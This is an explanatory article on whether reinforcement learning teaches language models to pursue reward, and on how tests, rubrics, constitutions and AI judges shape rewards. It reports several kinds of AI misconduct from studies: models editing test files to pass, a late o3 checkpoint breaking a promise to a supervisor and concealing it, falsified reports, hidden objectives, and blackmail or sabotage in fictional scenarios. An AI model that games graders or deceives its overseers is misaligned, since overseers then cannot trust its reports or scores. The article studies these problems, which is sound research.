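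Reward strengthens whatever produced a rewarded answer. That is how the training algorithm works, and it explains why ChatGPT mentioned goblins without assuming that it did so to score well. The claim that the model also forms some representation of its grader, meaning whatever scores its answers, and chooses answers to get a high score from it needs separate evidence.

### Turner's argument

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes a system's computations, but that the system mostly doesn't come to pursue reward itself. He imagines a person who trains an AI system by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the system does this, its computations are mostly about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those. The system may later learn that the button exists and what it does. But training has never strengthened a decision to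 get the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason why the system would try to seize it. He suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something any system would enjoy.

Training selects for models that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that these models need not aim for reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main goal. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a system gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects equally.

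Turner argues against a narrower claim than his title suggests. He calls a system a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. He expects capable systems to have some weaker, secondary motives related to reward. In a 2023 note, he also limited the argument to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which include the usual ones for preference training.

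### Why varied training might favour it

The argument is strongest if thoughts about reward are rare when reinforcement learning begins. By then, a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about graders, tests and reinforcement learning, and Turner wrote that he had not yet tried to analyse that case. He also conceded that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen reasoning about reward, since such reasoning could help with both mazes and sonnets, while a maze-solving trick helps only with mazes.

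A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose half of the model's answers to each kind of task come from a habit specific to that task, 1% come from reasoning about the grader, and both earn the same above-average reward. With only one kind of task, the habit gets 50 times as much reinforcement as the grader reasoning. If the developer spreads the same amount of training evenly over 100 kinds of task, each habit gets reinforcement from only 0.5% of all answers. Grader reasoning still gets it from 1%, provided that what the model learns on one task carries over to the others, so it grows faster than any single habit. If grader reasoning had started at only 0.5% of answers, 200 kinds of task would have had the same effect.

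*Physics of RL*, a forum post, reaches a similar result with a more detailed toy model. Enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end, however rare it is at the start. In this model, multiplying the variety by a roughly fixed factor can offset each tenfold drop in the starting probability of such reasoning.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research made this kind of reasoning more formal with a framework called trait selection decomposition, introduced in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). A trait here is a property of a model's behaviour that can become more or less common, such as reasoning about the grader. The framework breaks the change in a trait's rate during training into the separate pressures that cause it and quantifies each. The covariance rule predicts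 only where training should end up, while this framework is meant to identify the pressures at work along the way, so that developers can act on the cause of a bad trait. Van der Weij and colleagues report checking it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

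Doing what the user asked also carries over from mazes to sonnets, and in a model fine-tuned on example conversations it presumably starts out far more common than reasoning about graders. Reward-seeking therefore gains its advantage from tasks where the grader is wrong, not from variety alone. If a flawed check rewards the wrong thing on 5% of tasks, a model that follows the user's intention loses reward on those tasks, while a model that follows the grader doesn't. According to the theory, then, the quality of the reward matters more as training gets broader.

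Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that training could favour for the same reason, and that it is "far from certain" that any of them will arise.

### A model taught to please reward models

A model might learn the general aim of pleasing a reward model, rather than a collection of separate tricks. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built such a model to find out what it would look like, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on documents about 52 made-up biases of reward models. *Diff Mining* (2026) lists some of them. Reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, "even when this is completely inappropriate", and lower scores to Kotlin code that uses a feature called nullable types.

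The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases. It went on to exploit others that it had only read about. A specific habit, such as adding chocolate, can't explain this. The model had apparently learned something closer to "do whatever reward models score highly", and used what it had read to work out what that was.

Further training taught it to hide what it was doing, and four teams of people then investigated it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since released a version that anyone can study. *Diff Mining* describes one way to find the secret by looking for words that fine-tuning has made the model more likely to produce. These included "Chocolate", "Kotlin" and "AI", the last of which is the common theme of all 52 biases. The words reveal the subject of the hidden training better than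 they reveal the model's aim, because a model that had only read the documents might favour the same words.

This experiment is the closest to human preference training, because the biases were supposedly those of the kind of reward model that learns from raters. It is also thoroughly artificial, because the researchers planted the beliefs and rewarded the model for acting on them. They showed that the aim can generalise once a model has it, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

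### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To find out whether ordinary training has produced a reward-seeking model, researchers need to distinguish a model that tries to please its grader from one that tries to do what people intended. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Reading the model's written reasoning sometimes helps. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader was rewarding even ones. The model reasoned about this and answered 4. But a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

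The same researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour), wrote the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards changes what it does. The researchers test for this by changing those beliefs and observing how the model behaves.

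They started with trivial matters of programming style. In Python, a programmer can build a list with an explicit loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension, and neither is wrong. The researchers had a language model write thousands of fictional documents, such as training manuals and transcripts of company meetings. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers loops. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set, gave both copies the same programming tasks, and calculated:

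grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and the leadership doesn't − rate when the leadership prefers them and the grader doesn't

If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, even if it had a strong tendency to use comprehensions, because that tendency would raise both rates equally. A model that followed its developer over its grader would have a negative gap.

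The documents include a second party's preference because in early trials, when they gave only one, models assumed that the other parties agreed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European Union law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions. With only one party's preference given, a model trying to serve users could look like one trying to please a grader.

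The researchers taught these beliefs through fine-tuning because a model might doubt an odd claim in its prompt or take it for a test. The documents described only what each party rewarded, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. They trained each copy on about 20 million tokens of these documents.

### Does the test measure what it should?

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the test correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. For the grader-pleasing version, the gap between grader and user was 81 points. But on the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version still leaned slightly towards the grader, although less than the original gpt-oss-120b had. The researchers attribute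 this to how they trained that version rather than to the test, an explanation that is plausible but also favours their own method.

A better check used two models that Redwood Research had independently trained on programming tasks scored by automatic tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, and Redwood had separately got the impression that Kimi had learned the cheating less thoroughly. The fictional documents never mentioned editing test files, so the cheating models had become more responsive to graders in general.

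### The o3 run

The researchers then examined four checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the o3 that the public used. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of programming style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law that served as a control. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

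As training went on, the checkpoints on average increasingly favoured the grader over every other party. Their preferences among the other parties, such as between users and the leadership, changed much less. The shift towards the grader was steep on short Python problems and in a test about broken promises but inconsistent on two of the other sets of tasks, and the researchers don't know why.

The rise might have occurred because later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better. The flat results for the other pairings are evidence against this, but not decisive, because a model with no preference between users and the leadership would show no gap however well it had absorbed the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found that none accounted for the rise.

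Whether a model uses for-loops hardly matters, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed the two. The researchers then gave the model a task it couldn't complete without a certain file-editing tool, and made it promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in order to complete the task. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts.

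| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one attempt, the late checkpoint's reasoning cited the documents as showing that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It also predicted that the grader would run unit tests and that an honest refusal would fail them. The model then made the promise and broke it without telling the supervisor. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking. In a second test, where the model could avoid trouble only by falsifying a regulatory report, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

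The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before reading any of the documents, so the 87% isn't a sign that they taught it to lie. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty got rid of most of the lying, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. This suggests an easy way to get honest behaviour, but a model like this would also do well on any honesty test that it recognised as one, and developers would learn little from its score about what it does when it thinks nobody is grading.

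These results don't refute Turner. Breaking the promise also completed the task, so the late checkpoint never had to choose between reward and the task, and Turner defines a reward optimiser by that choice. The model that answered 4 comes closer, but it is a single hand-picked example. The o3 run does suggest that the "secondary" motives he allowed for can grow during training and can be strong enough to override an explicit promise.

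### Olmo 3

On 4 December 2026, a participant in the ARENA 9.0 course reported trying the same test on Olmo 3. Olmo's checkpoints are public, so anyone can compare the model before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Only OpenAI could make that comparison for o3. The effect did not replicate in Olmo, so *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) answers its title question with "No". The code, documents and test results are public.

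The two experiments differ in several ways that might matter:

- Olmo 3 had already been through DPO when its reinforcement learning began, while the o3 run had no safety training.
- Olmo's developers and OpenAI used different tasks and rewards, and probably very different amounts of reinforcement learning. If variety and flawed graders are what favour reward-seeking, a narrower run with cleaner checks should produce less of it.
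- vigji taught the beliefs by training adapters, small add-ons to the model, whereas the o3 researchers retrained the whole model. This can't be the full explanation, because adapters were enough to reveal a large gap in gpt-oss-120b.

A failure to find the effect is also hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the test worked reliably. They warn that finding no gap on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the training taught the beliefs badly. So "No" is too strong an answer for Olmo. The Olmo result is still a reason not to treat the o3 result as a law of reinforcement learning, since the o3 result comes from one run of one family of models, on mostly short tasks.

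Some hints come from other companies' models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Reward-seeking requires an awareness of graders that affects behaviour, but a model can have that awareness without preferring the grader to the user.

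### Does any of this apply to human raters?

The o3 and Olmo runs trained capabilities with automatic graders. Neither tested a model trained on human preferences, so applying their results to preference training is an inference.

There is some reason to think that training with a reward model could make a model pursue reward. A reward model is also a grader, and it scores answers to an enormous variety of requests, which is supposed to favour reward-seeking. It also has many flaws that a model could exploit. But a conversation about a deposit contains fewer clues about scoring than a programming task with a file of unit tests, and the graders that models reason about don't seem to be people. Bronson Schoen, one of the o3 researchers, agreed in a forum comment that the grader can't be identified with an actual human "who claps or frowns", and added that it doesn't seem to be another human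 authority either.

Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, conjectures that models follow automatic graders literally, but largely only where such graders are used, and that they try harder to work out what people mean when a person is judging. If so, this difference in behaviour depends on the model being able to tell the two settings apart. Puria worries that removing general information about graders from a model's training data as a precaution could make this harder and spread the literal behaviour to work that people judge.

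The answer matters for explaining sycophancy. A chatbot may agree with the tenant because training strengthened agreeable answers, which the covariance rule can explain without the model having any concept of a rater. Or it may agree because it has learned that raters like agreement. The contrastive test could in principle distinguish these explanations. Researchers would teach one copy of the model that raters reward agreement while users want correction, teach another copy the reverse, and check whether the two treated the tenant differently. The o3 experiments covered only programming style and honesty in agent tasks, so they did not test sycophancy.

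Comparisons that favour polite correction should weaken agreement if it is just a habit, but if the chatbot is trying to please raters, they might only update its beliefs about raters' tastes. Højmark and colleagues raise this possibility for safety training in general. In that case, the chatbot would correct the tenant wherever it expected a rater to reward correction, and the developer, who sees mostly those conversations, would have little reason to think anything was still wrong.

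## Do written rules, tests or AI judges close the gap?

AI critics, a penalty for agreeing and ratings given in hindsight are all meant to improve a reward that still depends on somebody's preference. A developer can instead reward the model for passing an automatic test, meeting the requirements on a checklist or scoring well with an AI judge that applies written principles.

### Automatic checks

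Software can check a model's final answer to a mathematics problem against the known one, or run a set of tests on a program it wrote. An answer that passes earns 1 and any other answer earns 0, however confident or flattering it is. These rewards have worked very well in mathematics and programming. They also avoid some of the problems with human raters, as Wen and colleagues found when they rewarded correct answers instead of convincing ones.

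But a test checks only what its writer thought to check. Suppose a task asks for a program that sorts lists, and the only test supplies 3, 1, 2 and expects 1, 2, 3. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 whatever list it receives earns the full reward. More tests would catch this program, but they wouldn't stop a model that has learned to edit the test files, like the ones Redwood Research trained.

To see how often models cheat, developers can set tasks that nobody could complete honestly, so a model that passes must have cheated. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes some of these tasks. Several are ordinary programming problems with an unachievable time limit or a demand for impossibly short code. Another, adapted from an OpenAI interview question, requires such accurate predictions that the model may train on the test data to reach them.

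OpenAI uses these tasks only to evaluate models, but a task that was accidentally impossible could do real damage in training. If the model cheats on one of 16 attempts, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +3.87 and each honest attempt −0.26. If it cheats on half of them, each cheating attempt gets only +1. GRPO therefore reinforces a cheating attempt most strongly when cheating is still rare.

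A right-or-wrong reward also depends only on the final answer, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound proof. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes checklists that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning. It also cites a study which found that combining automatic checks for questions with definite answers and checklists for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

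Even a real improvement is weak evidence that the reward was good. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models improved substantially although the rewards were spurious. Most requests also have no answer key, so no program can check, for example, whether the tenant got good advice.

### Splitting quality into items

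Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, extended automatic rewards to questions like this. For each question, a language model writes a rubric of 7 to 20 items, and an AI judge decides which of them an answer meets. The simplest version of the reward is:

reward = total weight of the items met / total weight of all items

A verifiable reward is then a rubric with a single item. The researchers set the weights by hand, giving 1.0 to an essential item, 0.9 to avoiding a pitfall, 0.7 to an important item and 0.3 to an optional one.

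One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. The rubric treats both the formula and the safe dose as essential. With the weights above, an answer that used the formula and the patient's data correctly but recommended all 780 units would still earn 1.7 out of 5.3, about a third of the available reward, because a weighted sum gives points for correct working even when the recommended dose is dangerous.

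To test the method, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They then scored it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics.

| What the judge used to score answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
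| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone raised the score by almost 8 points, about as much as a rubric written without one. The best result needed both, so some of the gain came from the knowledge in the reference answers rather than the checklist format. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which suits a model trained on them. In the main experiments, rubrics beat plain AI marks by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench but only up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions.

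In the rubric rows of the table, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, which generally worked better than adding up weighted items. Labelling some items as more important than others didn't help, and neither did including pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the AI-written pitfalls were too vague, because writing a good one requires predicting a model's likely mistakes.

### The same two answers under three rewards

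Suppose the law where the tenant lives gives landlords 30 days to return a deposit. The careful answer is unchanged. The blunt answer still tells the tenant that the landlord is breaking the law and that they should demand the money today, but now also gives the 30-day deadline and names the court that handles such disputes.

If 75% of raters still prefer the careful answer, it wins on human preference. A five-item rubric, using the weights above, gives the same winner:

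| Item | Weight | Careful | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that landlords can't charge for ordinary wear | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Avoids treating a disputed point as certain | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Gives the correct deadline | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Suggests something to ask the landlord for | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Names the right court | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.72 | 0.47 |

Suppose the developer instead uses a factual test that checks the deadline, because software can easily check a number. The blunt answer scores 1 and the careful one scores 0, the same score a wrong deadline would get.

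The rubric's result can also change with the weights or the judge, even when the answers stay the same. With equal weights, the two answers tie at 0.60. Under the original weights, a lenient judge might decide that "he is breaking the law" implies the point about ordinary wear, which would raise the blunt answer's score to 0.75, enough to win.

None of these rewards is clearly right. If the carpet is only worn and the 30 days have passed, the deadline may be the most useful fact for the tenant. If the carpet has burns, the blunt answer could lead the tenant to take a losing case to court.

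### What a model learns from a checklist

Lenient marking is common, and training exploits it. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, where Gunjal's team also worked, used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. One AI judge gave the reward, and a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked its decisions. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of the judge's newly credited items that all three panel members rejected.

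| | Weaker judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Stronger judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28% |
| Change in overall quality, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

The last two rows come from AI judges who rated answers on a seven-point scale without seeing the rubric.

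With the weaker judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off, as is usual in over-optimisation. This judge made three kinds of mistake about equally often: it credited answers that met only part of an item, treated unstated points as stated, or accepted statements that were on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

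On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to spot such a peak without a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less likely those answers became when the rubric was removed. This difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In the runs with the weaker judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, although the training reward did not indicate when to stop.

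A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Using the rubric must therefore have reversed the panel's verdict on at least 64% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete, but much less concise, relevant and accurate.

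The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to correctness or things to avoid. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

This evidence is correlational, and the researchers ran each training set-up only once. The panel consists of AI models, which may share blind spots with the training judges. But AI judges usually err in favour of long answers, and here they preferred the shorter ones, so that bias can't explain the result.

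Models also exploit rubrics differently from automatic tests. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained on verifiable rewards tend to exploit explicit rules, while models trained on rubrics use flattery, self-praise and padding. These are harder to detect because they look like ordinary writing. A proposed remedy could appear to reduce exploitation merely by slowing training, so *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the training reward alongside a stronger judge's scores.

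### From Constitutional AI to the Model Spec

A developer can write general principles and have an AI model apply them, instead of writing a new rubric for every question. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 as Constitutional AI. Their model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a written principle and revised it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these revisions. An AI model then compared pairs of new answers using the principles, and the researchers used its choices to train a reward model. The AI comparisons covered only harmlessness, and people still supplied those for helpfulness.

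Anyone can read and edit a list of principles, which is an advantage over thousands of unexplained choices. But the reward still comes from a reward model trained on comparisons, and a language model can exploit that reward model.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Quan Cheng, 2026) argues that Constitutional AI works because its principles mostly describe what a model shouldn't do. Cheng says the reasons one answer is better than another depend on context in endless ways, whereas errors such as a false statement or instructions for making malware are separate, checkable and limited in number. He argues that with enough prohibitions, whatever remains will be acceptable. He cites research in which penalising wrong solutions, without rewarding right ones, matched the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO on mathematics.

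That research, though, had a definite way to tell which solutions were wrong. The rubric results suggest that it is very hard to list the possible errors in medicine. A refusal also breaks very few prohibitions, as when the chatbots wouldn't explain how to stop a computer process. Cheng accepts that helpfulness and tone need positive guidance. He also writes that Claude is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on preferences, citing Sharma and colleagues, but in their tests Claude 1.3 nearly always backed down when a user objected.

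Anthropic has moved away from lists of prohibitions. The constitution it published in January 2026 mostly explains the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them, and keeps only a few absolute limits. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI measures compliance by writing prompts aimed at particular clauses and checking each answer against the clause.

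Publishing a rule doesn't make a model follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users.

### How biased are AI judges?

An AI judge can apply the same principle repeatedly without tiring, but it has consistent biases of its own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reviews several. Swapping the order of two answers can change which one wins, longer answers tend to win, and judges tend to favour text they wrote.

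Order bias is the easiest to correct, because a developer can run each comparison in both orders and average the results. Length bias is harder to correct, because some long answers are better.

Self-preference is difficult to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answer when that answer is better. Researchers can separate bias from accurate judgement by using questions with known answers, where a judge shows bias if it prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one.

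Preventing a model from judging itself isn't enough to avoid the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from the same family and models that behave like them. One suspected cause is a preference for predictable text. Rubrics don't remove the bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins found same-family preference in rubric-based evaluation in 2026. When the judge and the trained model come from the same family, part of any rise in reward may reflect this bias. If the developer then evaluates the model with the same judge, the results will contain the same error.

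Judges also vary widely in leniency. Before any training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with the majority verdict of their panel on about 1,000 medical prompts. GPT-5 wrongly credited 4.4% of rubric items, GPT-4o-mini 10.3% and Qwen3-30B-A3B 37.1%. Qwen wrongly rejected only 1.0%, so nearly all its mistakes favoured the model being graded, which is the kind of mistake that training can exploit.

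### Training on reasons

A model might follow written principles more reliably if it learned the reasons behind them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. In fictional scenarios, the model could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned copies on different examples:

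| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the model doesn't misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action in nearly the same situation helped surprisingly little. Selecting examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse, probably because that model was bad at identifying the right behaviour in these scenarios.

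The advice examples, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, produced the best overall result on a broader test of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods. Training on cases like the test can therefore make the test unreliable without fixing the model's behaviour in other situations.

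The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, misbehaviour rose to 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

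Kutasov and colleagues write that developers still need a way to make rewards consistent with the constitution. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from exploiting a flawed reward.

OpenAI's results from two months earlier were less encouraging. Its researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another copy on documents about AI systems that behave badly. The two copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. They didn't differ consistently in realistic conversations, and their average scores on agent tasks weren't significantly different from each other or from those of a model trained on neither set. On one benchmark, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better.

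The two studies used different training, so their results don't directly contradict each other. OpenAI used general fiction and reports about AI systems, and left out safety training. Anthropic used documents describing Claude's intended character, along with carefully written conversations. Still, OpenAI's result makes it hard to believe that training a model on descriptions of good behaviour is enough.

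Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey works at the same company as Kutasov and was writing seven months later. His remark about generalisation isn't a controlled experiment, but it draws on experience with newer models. Kutasov's results are good evidence that reasons teach more than test-like cases do, but they don't show that a model given reasons will apply them everywhere.

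### Who chooses the rules and the weights?

With a rubric, nobody has to compare the tenant's two answers, though someone must first decide that explaining ordinary wear is worth 1.0 and giving the deadline 0.7. If a model writes the rubric from a reference answer, that decision mostly moves to whoever wrote the answer. Even a mathematics test reflects someone's choice to score only the final number and ignore how clear the explanation is.

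People also choose the judge, partly based on cost. Mahmoud and colleagues note that GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini, which is one reason developers keep using weak judges. The panel's members agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as human graders agree with one another, so even experts differ over whether an answer meets an item in a fixed rubric.

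Facts can settle some of these choices. A court's rules determine the correct deadline, and experiments can show that a certain weight produces longer answers. But facts can't determine how much accuracy a developer should give up for an answer that a worried tenant will understand, or how much the landlord's interests should count. The five items in the tenant's rubric all concern advice to the tenant, and none covers what a landlord may fairly charge for. If the developer published the rubric, the landlord could point to that omission, which would be much harder to find in thousands of raters' votes.
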